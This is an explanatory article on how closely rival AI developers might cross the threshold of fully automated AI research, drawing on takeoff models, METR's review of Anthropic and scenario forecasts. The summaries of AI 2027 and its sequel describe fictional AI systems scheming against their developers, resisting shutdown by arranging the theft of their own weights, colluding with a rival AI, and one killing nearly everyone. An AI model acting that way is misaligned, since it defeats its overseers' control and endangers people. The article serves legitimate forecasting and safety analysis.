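# Near-ties among AI developers at the threshold of automated AI research

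## What a near-tie at the automation threshold is

The companies that build the most capable AI systems use those systems to help build the next ones. If AI came to do nearly all of that work, AI progress could speed up greatly, since each new system would be a better researcher than the one before. In a near-tie, two or more developers reach that stage so close together that none is far ahead when a rival arrives. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or states, such as the United States and China.

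*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the tasks of AI research and development by the two jobs that drive research at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and build datasets. AI has so far helped most visibly with engineering, especially coding.

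The automation threshold is the point at which AI systems can do nearly all AI research and development, including the work scientists do, without human researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a similar threshold, a system that could replace any remote research worker at a company advancing the state of the art. As far as outsiders know, no developer has reached the automation threshold yet. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

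### The feedback loop and the parameter r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what might happen at the threshold. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

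The first enlargement could be enormous. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, which Chan and colleagues take to be uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do.

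The loop could also run quickly if the improvements are in software. A lab can use a better training method almost immediately, but it has to wait years for factories to produce a better chip. This is why there is interest in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, meaning an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Takeoff is a broader term for the period of faster progress that automated research may bring, from the automation threshold to systems far beyond human experts, whether or not the acceleration is that abrupt.

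Several things limit how much automation can speed up AI research. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and additional researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need computing power and training needs data. A few tasks that AI cannot do might hold up all the rest. And some steps simply take time, such as training a large model, which can run for three months or more.

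The parameter r is an attempt to say whether the loop beats the diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour speeds things up, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. (For gains in ability, as opposed to efficiency, the authors admit that this proportionality is questionable.) The growth rate of A then varies as A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ exceeds β, or, writing r for λ/β, if r is greater than 1. At exactly 1 progress continues at a constant rate, and with r below 1 it fades.

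Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. With that difference, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

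The 17-month figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. The 90% intervals around the three estimates of r run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three are consistent with no acceleration. The historical data come from years when computing power grew very fast, and that growth may explain some of the apparent progress in software, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it higher. The calculation also assumes no shortage of computing power or data. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

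### Measuring the lag against the takeoff

The lag is the calendar time between when the first developer crosses the automation threshold and when a given rival does. Whether a lag amounts to a near-tie depends on how much progress the leader makes during it, so a lag of a few weeks is not always a tie, and a lag of a year is not always a clear win. A two-month lag is small if takeoff lasts five years, but if takeoff lasts six weeks, a rival two months behind crosses the threshold after takeoff has ended.

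A near-tie is a lag short enough, compared with the length of the takeoff, that the rival crosses the threshold before the leader is far ahead. The result is a parallel takeoff, in which two or more developers go through the acceleration during the same period. No particular ratio of lag to takeoff length marks the boundary, and estimates of the takeoff's length differ too widely to justify choosing one. The outer limit is the point at which the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a term Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A rival's crossing no longer matters after that point, but a leader can be far ahead well before it.

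Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests of AI models into a single Capabilities Index, and it estimates that the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year. At that pace, a two-month lag is a gap of 2.5 points. If progress ran ten times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of 25 points, and two laboratories that had looked like equals would be about as far apart as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release 21 months later, in September 2026.

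Progress would build up to the tenfold pace gradually after the crossing. On the curve that Chan and colleagues calculate, the pace two months after full automation is only about 12% faster than on the first day, and it takes a little over nine months to double. If index points rise in step with software quality, the leader would be less than three points ahead when a rival with a two-month lag crossed. The 25-point gap would come much later, and only if the lag were still two months by then, which it may not be. A large training run takes longer than two months, so the leader might not have finished training its next big model when the rival crossed.

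Eth and Davidson argue that shortly after the threshold a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would be much faster than today's almost immediately. The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump because it assumes progress starts at the present pace. If the jump is real and large, the rival loses more than three points from a two-month lag. However, some of the jump may come in the years before the threshold, as AI takes over one task after another, and there are signs that this has begun.

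### Gradual and secret crossings

The best evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's own version of the Epoch index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers were still running the process and used the models mainly as assistants. The speed of progress can therefore double well before developers reach the automation threshold.

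A threshold that developers approach in this way has no obvious date. Anthropic has tried to fix a date for an earlier and much simpler line. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that the company drew this line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up the research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version, which METR read, hedged more and gave a best guess slightly below two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

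Eleven weeks of access did not settle the number either. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 once models from other laboratories are included. If a company and its auditor cannot agree on when research became twice as fast, they are unlikely to agree on the week in which AI became able to do nearly all of it.

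A near-tie can be established without knowing exactly when each laboratory crossed the threshold. Suppose that two laboratories each cross at an unknown time within a four-month window, and that the windows overlap. Nobody could say which crossed first, but the lag between them could be at most eight months. If takeoff lasts several years, that is short enough to count as a near-tie. The uncertainty would rule out this conclusion only if takeoff were about as short as the windows themselves.

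METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation. If it does, a laboratory may build up a lead before reaching the threshold, and two developers could cross a month apart with the leader already well ahead. A near-tie must therefore be judged by both the lag between crossings and the gap in capability on the day the leader crosses.

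Another problem is that secrecy can hide acceleration. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which an enormous acceleration inside AI companies has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act in the outside world. Something milder is already happening. The speed-up at Anthropic is hard to see in its public models, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it shows up when the company's unreleased models are added to the graph. Three of these models finished training between July and October.

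Anthropic also removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's reason was to hold back "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision on the grounds that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. This concern is understandable, but it also gives a laboratory a motive to hide the facts that a rival would use to estimate the lag.

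The lag is most sensibly measured from the first developer's crossing of the threshold to the second's, regardless of when either announces it. A laboratory that crosses in March and keeps quiet until September still crossed in March. Secrecy does change what developers believe about the race. Two developers may be in a near-tie while each thinks it is alone, or they may look level on their public models when one has been in takeoff for months. Arguments about how developers behave in a close race generally depend on what the developers believe, so a short lag is not enough to support them.

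### Different tasks, unequal hardware

Suppose one laboratory has automated all of its engineering, and another has automated the scientists' work of choosing hypotheses and designing experiments. They have not tied at the threshold, because neither has crossed it. Each still depends on people for a large part of its research, which severely limits the speed-up. If engineering took half the time in a project whose steps follow one another, even instantaneous engineering would only double the pace, because the human half would take as long as before.

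The two laboratories are therefore level in a sense, but there is no lag to measure until one of them closes its remaining gap. Their position is also unstable, because a laboratory that bought, copied or stole the other's methods might have both halves at once and cross the threshold well ahead of it. What such laboratories still cannot automate is a better guide to how close they are than the percentage they have automated.

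Two laboratories can cross the threshold at the same time and still be unequal if one has more hardware. Suppose they cross on the same day with equally good systems, but one has ten times as many chips to run them on. If the larger laboratory could run 20 million automated researchers, the smaller could run 2 million. It is hard to say how much slower the smaller one's progress would be. Its researchers would duplicate less of one another's work, which narrows the difference. But it would probably also have fewer chips for experiments, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether experiments would hold back progress.

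A near-tie means that developers cross the threshold at nearly the same time. It can begin without parity, meaning rough equality of power or capability. The case also shows that "can" includes a condition on price, because the system must be cheap enough to run to replace the workforce. If a system matches the best human researchers but its owner can afford to run only a handful of copies, the laboratory has not, for practical purposes, crossed the threshold.

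### What the laboratories say about themselves

With definitions in hand, one would like to know which company is closest. The companies publish figures, but each counts something different.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. Its next goal, quoted by Toner and colleagues, is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is much nearer to the automation threshold. On 17 November the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its own scheme for dangerous capabilities, making it the first model at that level that the company has offered to outside users, according to the passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)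 in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model said in informal internal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

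The four measures of how far AI has taken over a single company's research (26%, over 80%, a factor of 12, and the factor of about 1.9 that METR estimated from benchmark scores) do not contradict one another. A programmer may produce 12 times as much code while the laboratory as a whole moves twice as fast, because coding is not the only thing that limits the laboratory's speed. The polls deserve the least weight. METR had already found in its May review that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic was too small and too coarsely worded to show much.

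Google has been vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote a company statement that it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". The source for more recent remarks is a personal newsletter, so they call for some caution. In *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months.

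The three companies' figures can't be converted to a common unit, so they don't support a ranking. An AI research intern that works for days on well-defined tasks might account for 5% of a laboratory's research or 40%, depending on how much of the research is well defined. A 26% share might consist of long projects or many short ones. "Almost all work" describes how widely people use AI, and would be true of a laboratory where AI did little more than tidy code. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the automation share, on the computing power that goes to AI-directed experiments, or on how much AI's ideas contribute to better models. Such figures might support a ranking if they used common definitions. The present ones are equally compatible with a near-tie and with a one-year lead for any of the three companies.

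### Companies and states

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and a near-tie between them would be a different event from a near-tie between the United States and China. The lag between two countries is the time between the first developer crossing the threshold in one and the first crossing it in the other. Three American companies could cross within a month while the best Chinese developer was still two years away, or one American and one Chinese developer could cross at about the same time with all the others far behind.

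A state may not have crossed the threshold when a company on its territory has, because the government must also know about the crossing and be able to use the system. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside the company seeing it, since developers use their strongest systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules either miss such use or do not specify what companies must report. A government might learn of its own country's lead late, possibly after a foreign intelligence service does.

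The stakes also differ between companies and states. Companies in one country compete under a government that can regulate them, force them to share or take them over, and a company that comes second ordinarily loses money and customers. Rival states have no such government above them. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that its rivals, anticipating this, could be tempted to strike or threaten first. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore mainly a worry about states, but the distinction would weaken if a company's systems became so capable that its own government could no longer check it, which Chan and colleagues also take seriously as a possibility.

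## How often forecasts and scenarios have rivals crossing together

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of an AI takeoff, describes a close race between two countries, but not between companies in the same country. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates AI research in the summer of 2027. Its American competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. Its nearest rival by then is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company two months behind.

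Even a handful of scenarios cannot show how often rivals would cross the automation threshold together, because the writers choose the lag between developers, usually at the start, and work out what follows from it. But scenario writers do have to commit to where each developer is in a given month, and critics of *AI 2027* attacked it on this point.

### A Chinese rival two months behind

DeepCent catches up mainly by theft. In mid-2026 it is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, partly in smuggled or outdated chips, and its government begins to merge the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights (the trained parameters) of Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. DeepCent then has to get the stolen model to run efficiently, while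 OpenBrain moves on to Agent-3. DeepCent is two months behind in August, September and October.

The steady lag is a little odd, because in August OpenBrain's AI systems multiply the pace of its algorithmic research by 25, while DeepCent's multiply the pace of its own by 10. OpenBrain also has twice DeepCent's computing power, the Americans have just caught the last Chinese spy, and new export restrictions on chips make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

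The other American companies do worse than DeepCent. In July 2027 they release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind. The White House draws up a plan to take their data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead comes under threat. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain crosses the automation threshold in August 2027, when it has a "superhuman AI researcher". This system can do all the cognitive work of AI research as well as the best people, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Four months later, in December, OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A rival two months behind would cross the threshold halfway through this takeoff. By September, however, OpenBrain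 is doing a year's worth of algorithmic research every week, so two months of its work equal more than eight years at the old pace. DeepCent would therefore still be far behind, even though it would cross in time to have its own takeoff.

Whether this counts as a near-tie depends on the speed of the takeoff. *AI 2027* presents the pace of 2027 as roughly a median guess, with anything up to about five times slower or faster also plausible. At a fifth of that speed, the four-month takeoff would last 20 months, and a two-month lag would clearly be a near-tie. At five times the speed, the takeoff would end in 24 days, before DeepCent crossed the threshold.

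OpenBrain's leaders act as if the race were tied. In the autumn the safety team finds signs that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model, is working against the company, and asks to stop using it. Opponents argue that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is just two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Its next model strikes a deal with DeepCent's weaker one, the two governments sign a treaty that is really a bargain between the AI systems, and in 2030 the resulting joint system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people remain in control. DeepCent's lag is the same in both versions up to the split, so it cannot explain why humanity survives in only one.

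### The objection that the companies are closer

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms agreed with most of the scenario but thought it "very wrong" to assume a single front-runner with competitors three or more months behind. He pointed out that OpenAI had lost its clear lead, and he expected the companies to stay close because researchers change employers and talk to one another, results get published, and spies steal secrets. *AI 2027 Response* similarly objects that the story has essentially two players and overlooks companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose political influence would also complicate any attempt to nationalise AI development.

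Someone on the *AI 2027* side conceded part of this in the thread under Harms's post. They wrote that over the previous six months they had come to see the race as more "neck-and-neck" and had moved away from this aspect of the scenario, though they still considered a single leader a reasonable guess. They argued that if the race was close because OpenAI had faltered, regression to the mean would give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

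Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusual value to be followed by a more typical one. The argument therefore depends on what size of lead is typical, which is unclear. If a lead of a couple of months is normal and OpenAI's stumble made the race unusually close, the gap should widen again. But OpenAI's early lead may have been unusual, in which case the field has already returned to its normal state, a close race. A few years of history with a handful of companies is hardly enough to tell which is right.

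The reply is also a bigger concession than it seems, because a couple of months is less than the 3 to 9 months in the scenario. A two-month lead is a near-tie if takeoff lasts 17 months, which follows from Chan and colleagues' central estimates. Even with the scenario's four-month takeoff, the second American company would be roughly where DeepCent was.

### A scenario that starts with a near-tie

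The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the timeline of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, but makes the race closer. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2.

The American companies begin to progress at different speeds. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in internal signals that people cannot read, which makes the models more capable. Elaris keeps to readable text for longer so that it can spot misbehaviour, but this slows it down. By the summer OpenBrain's lead is growing, and in September it has the first superhuman AI researcher, Agent-4.

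The second developer to cross the threshold is Chinese. Agent-4 has goals of its own and expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights in early October. The American president then orders OpenBrain to turn Agent-4 off, which leaves the United States behind China by early November. In response, the government moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which merged with NeuroMorph in October. Elaris soon has more than 300,000 automated researchers at work, and the United States narrowly regains the lead in December.

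Three companies that were a month apart in January have become one by November, leaving a near-tie between two countries. The lag between the countries is only about a month because of theft. DeepCent might have crossed much later if it had relied on its own research.

The story ends with an arms control treaty and a secret agreement among the AI systems to divide outer space. DeepCent's model gets half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elaris's model, which serves the United States and its allies, the remaining quarter. Humanity survives, but the scenario doesn't show that the closer race is the reason, because other things change too. Its writer deliberately made a second change, so that Agent-4 now resists being shut down. He also assumed that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, is slightly easier and that the American government reacts more competently. He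 argues that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one solves alignment, but acknowledges that he is more optimistic about the problem than the rest of the team.

### Speed and concentration

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, places five scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of the most advanced development. How close developers are to one another is not the main variable. The scenarios include a plateau in capabilities, dominance by a few corporations, geopolitical competition, and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

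An industry with four leading companies may be equally concentrated whether they are level or spaced a year apart, but they could tie only if they were level. In the "Big AI" scenario, a handful of American giants dominate, and China falls behind for lack of chips. But AI agents still need human oversight, so nobody crosses the automation threshold and there is no lag to measure, however well matched the giants are.

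One ending of "The Plateau" is a clear case of one developer catching up with another. In 2027, FrontierAI makes a breakthrough with AI agents that work reliably for long periods. Competitors hire away its researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later, OmniAI matches the breakthrough with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and criminals soon use versions without safeguards. The four-month delay does OmniAI little harm because FrontierAI has no automated researchers to widen its lead.

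| Scenario | First to cross | Nearest rivals | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, "race" | OpenBrain (US), August 2027 | DeepCent (China) 2 months behind; US companies about 6 | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" | OpenBrain, August 2027 | The same, up to the split in October 2027 | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4; people remain in control |
| AI Futures Project, near-tie version | OpenBrain, September 2027 | US companies 1 month behind in January, more by summer; DeepCent about 1 month behind, by theft | Treaty between states; AI systems keep three quarters of outer space |
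| Özcan and colleagues, "The Plateau" | Nobody | In one ending, 4 months behind on a single breakthrough | Useful, widely shared AI, or a wave of cybercrime |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Big AI" | Nobody | A few US giants, with China behind | An economy of AI agents, or companies that governments cannot challenge |

The three OpenBrain stories come from one group and share a leading developer, a timeline and much of their plot, so they represent little more than one opinion about how close the race will be. That opinion changed between 2025 and 2026.

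### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and respond to one another's moves, could in principle show how often the race is close. About 25 of them informed *AI 2027*, but the scenario includes no figures on how many games were close or how they ended. The person who replied to Harms noted that the exercises do not lump the American companies together as the scenario does. Harms encouraged Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, to compile statistics on the outcomes from his notes.

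The closest thing to a result is a comment Kokotajlo added to the 2026 scenario. He found its months of geopolitical upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he took the pattern seriously because such things happen "quite often" in the exercises his group runs. That could mean 5 games in 25, or 15 in 25. He also thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

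A complete record of the games would still not show how likely a close race is, because the organisers decide where the players start. It could show how people behave once a race is close, but only if the organisers ran the same game with different opening gaps, say ten times with a one-month gap and ten times with a nine-month gap, and compared the results. If the players in both sets raced equally hard, the size of the gap would matter less than people think.

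### Models and forecasts of the first developer

Quantitative models of takeoff usually leave rivals out. The forecasts that accompany *AI 2027* estimate when OpenBrain will have an AI system that outperforms its best programmers and how long each later step will take. For each step, the forecasters estimate how long people working alone would need, then how much AI would speed them up. Chan and colleagues' equation likewise has a single stock of software and a single research workforce. Such models produce dates and durations for one developer, so they cannot show a tie, whatever the inputs. A RAND model includes two rival blocs, so it can show a tie.

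Running a one-developer model separately for each rival would not be enough, because independent runs could draw a fast takeoff for one company and a slow one for the other, exaggerating the gap between them. Much of what makes these forecasts uncertain, such as the value of r, concerns AI research in general and would be much the same for both companies.

Forecasts of dates have the same limitation. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) forecasts when a company at the frontier would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The two-year gap between their medians is a disagreement about when AI will first reach this level, not evidence that the second company will get there two years after the first.

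On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, the questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, also concern the first developer. In mid-2026 its forecasters put the chance that this developer would be part of a for-profit corporation at 87%, and part of a government project at 11%. Another question is about who will develop the first AGI, but none of the AGI questions listed with it covers how long the second developer will take to follow. The forecasters expected superintelligence a median of 28 months after a weak form of AGI, with a range from about 8 to 117 months. If takeoff took 28 months, a lag of three or four months would be a near-tie, although weak AGI may not arrive at the same time as the automation threshold.

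Forecasts of which company will cross first do not show how far ahead it will be. Forecasters who give each of four companies a 25% chance may expect all four to cross within weeks of each other, or they may be sure that one will win by two years but have no idea which.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read a high chance of being first as a sign of a large lead. Suppose one company expects to cross two months before its rival, and each date has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one month. The favourite then has a 92% chance of being first, but there is also a 76% chance that the two cross within three months of each other.

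### The arithmetic of a tie

A forecast of the gap would have to separate two kinds of uncertainty. As an illustration, write the date on which a developer crosses the threshold as

T = m + S + e

where m is the expected date, S is an error common to all developers, and e is an error specific to this one. S covers whatever would delay or hasten everybody, for instance if present methods turn out to be inadequate or AI research turns out to be easier than it looked. A failed training run or a clever idea that stays secret belongs in e. The gap between developers 1 and 2 is then

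T₁ − T₂ = (m₁ − m₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

and S has cancelled out. A forecaster can be unsure of the date by many years and still expect the first two developers to cross a few months apart.

Suppose two developers have the same expected crossing date, and the errors specific to each are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 6 months. The difference between their errors then has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 months, so they cross within 3 months of each other 28% of the time. If each developer's standard deviation is 2 months, they do so 71% of the time.

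Treating uncertainty that developers share as if it were specific to each one makes ties look much too rare. If each developer's date has a total standard deviation of 24 months, but the specific part is still only 6 months, treating the two dates as independent gives a 7% chance that they fall within three months of each other. The correct figure is still 28%.

The next calculation adds an expected lead. Its percentages are again illustrative, and each is the chance that two developers cross within 3 months of each other.

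| Specific uncertainty of each developer (standard deviation) | Same expected date | Expected 2 months apart | Expected 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 60% | 14% |
| 6 months | 28% | 27% | 22% |

Harms and the *AI 2027* side disagree about whether the companies are level or a couple of months apart. That is the difference between the first two columns of percentages, and it matters less than the difference between the rows. The chance of a tie between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depends less on which is slightly ahead today than on how far luck and private discoveries could spread out the dates when they cross the threshold.

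When one rival is well behind, however, uncertainty makes a tie more likely. If China's best developer expects to cross six months after America's, predictable progress would keep them about six months apart. More uncertainty raises the chance of a tie from 14% to 22%, because the leader may be delayed or the follower may progress faster than expected.

Extra competitors also shrink the gap between the first and second developers to cross. With a specific uncertainty of 6 months and equal expected dates, that gap averages 6.8 months for two developers, 5.1 for three and 4.4 for four. With four, the first two cross within 3 months of each other 44% of the time. Raising the specific uncertainty from 2 months to 24 leaves each of the four with a 25% chance of winning, but widens the average gap from about a month and a half to nearly 18 months.

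Which uncertainties are shared depends on which developers one compares. In *AI 2027*, Taiwan makes more than 80% of American AI chips. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore delay all the American companies together and do little to change the gaps between them, but it could greatly change the gap between America and China. An American ban on chip exports also changes that gap, but in America's favor. More of the uncertainty is therefore specific to one side when the rivals are states, so a forecast that two American companies will finish close together does not automatically apply to the United States and China.

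The assumption of independent errors is also too simple. If one company's discovery leaks to another, both may reach the threshold sooner. If such leaks made half of the variance in the developer-specific errors common to both developers, the 28% would rise to 38%. Any speed-up before the threshold may have the opposite effect by widening a small early difference between developers. The size of the specific error therefore depends on how much the developers have in common, including chips and staff, and how quickly each learns what the others have found.

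## Why rival developers advance at a similar pace

Rival AI developers could stay close together for two reasons. First, they rely on much the same chips, data, research and investors, so a shortage or a breakthrough tends to affect all of them. Second, they watch one another, which creates a demonstration effect. Once a company shows that something works, its rivals know it is worth attempting, even if the company does not explain how it succeeded.

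Secrecy would weaken the demonstration effect much more than it would weaken the effect of common inputs. Companies with the same chips and ideas might reach the automation threshold at about the same time without knowing anything about each other. A demonstration cannot help a rival until the rival hears of it, and a company that had automated its research might tell nobody.

### Common inputs

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google designs its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both. It prints the finest circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. New generations of chips therefore reach the leading American developers at around the same time.

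The developers also train on much the same public text, and several have hired the same contractors, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, to supply examples written by experts. Nvidia and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic, its direct competitor. When investors become more enthusiastic about AI, all the developers can buy more chips.

Rival developers also use similar methods. The leading language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how OpenAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba improved their models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers so that it produces more of them.

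Developers that share the same inputs don't necessarily advance at the same pace. TSMC can sell most of its output to one customer, and during a shortage, extra chips for one developer leave fewer for others. Some delays also affect only one developer, such as the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic each made in 2026.

American and Chinese developers have less in common. Export controls prohibit the sale of ASML's most advanced machines and Nvidia's best chips to China, though published research moves freely between the two countries. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap can't be attributed to chips alone, but it is longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies.

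### Independent discovery

People often make the same discovery separately. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the telephone and the planet Neptune. They argued that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients are available. The sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 such cases in 1961, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and 34 involved four or more.

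There is at least one good example from AI. In 2022 Google DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which show how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

These lists leave out discoveries that only one person made. Simultaneous discoveries are easier to notice because they lead to quarrels over priority and sometimes to lawsuits. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in 1963 that Merton's counts are compatible with most discoveries having a single discoverer. If a thousand people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples, then on average exactly two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases and exactly three in 61, close to Merton's 179 and 51. But one person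 alone reaches for 368 of the apples, and nobody reaches for another 368.

An opposite bias makes multiple discoveries look rarer. Merton pointed out that scientists often abandon work when they read that somebody else has finished it, so some apparently solitary discoveries would have been made more than once if the others had continued. AI companies have less reason to stop, since a model that comes second can still attract customers.

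Independent discoveries can also happen years apart. Newton worked out calculus about a decade before Leibniz, and both still count as independent discoverers. The historical lists are some evidence that several developers will eventually find a way to automate AI research, but weak evidence that they will do so within months of each other.

### OpenAI's o1 and its successors

The best-documented demonstration effect in recent AI began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first model to reason through a problem in writing, in a "chain of thought", before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a demanding mathematics exam for American high-school students, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

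OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1's chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the way it calculated rewards. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage", although it published a few as examples. Outside researchers were soon considering four hypotheses about how o1 worked.

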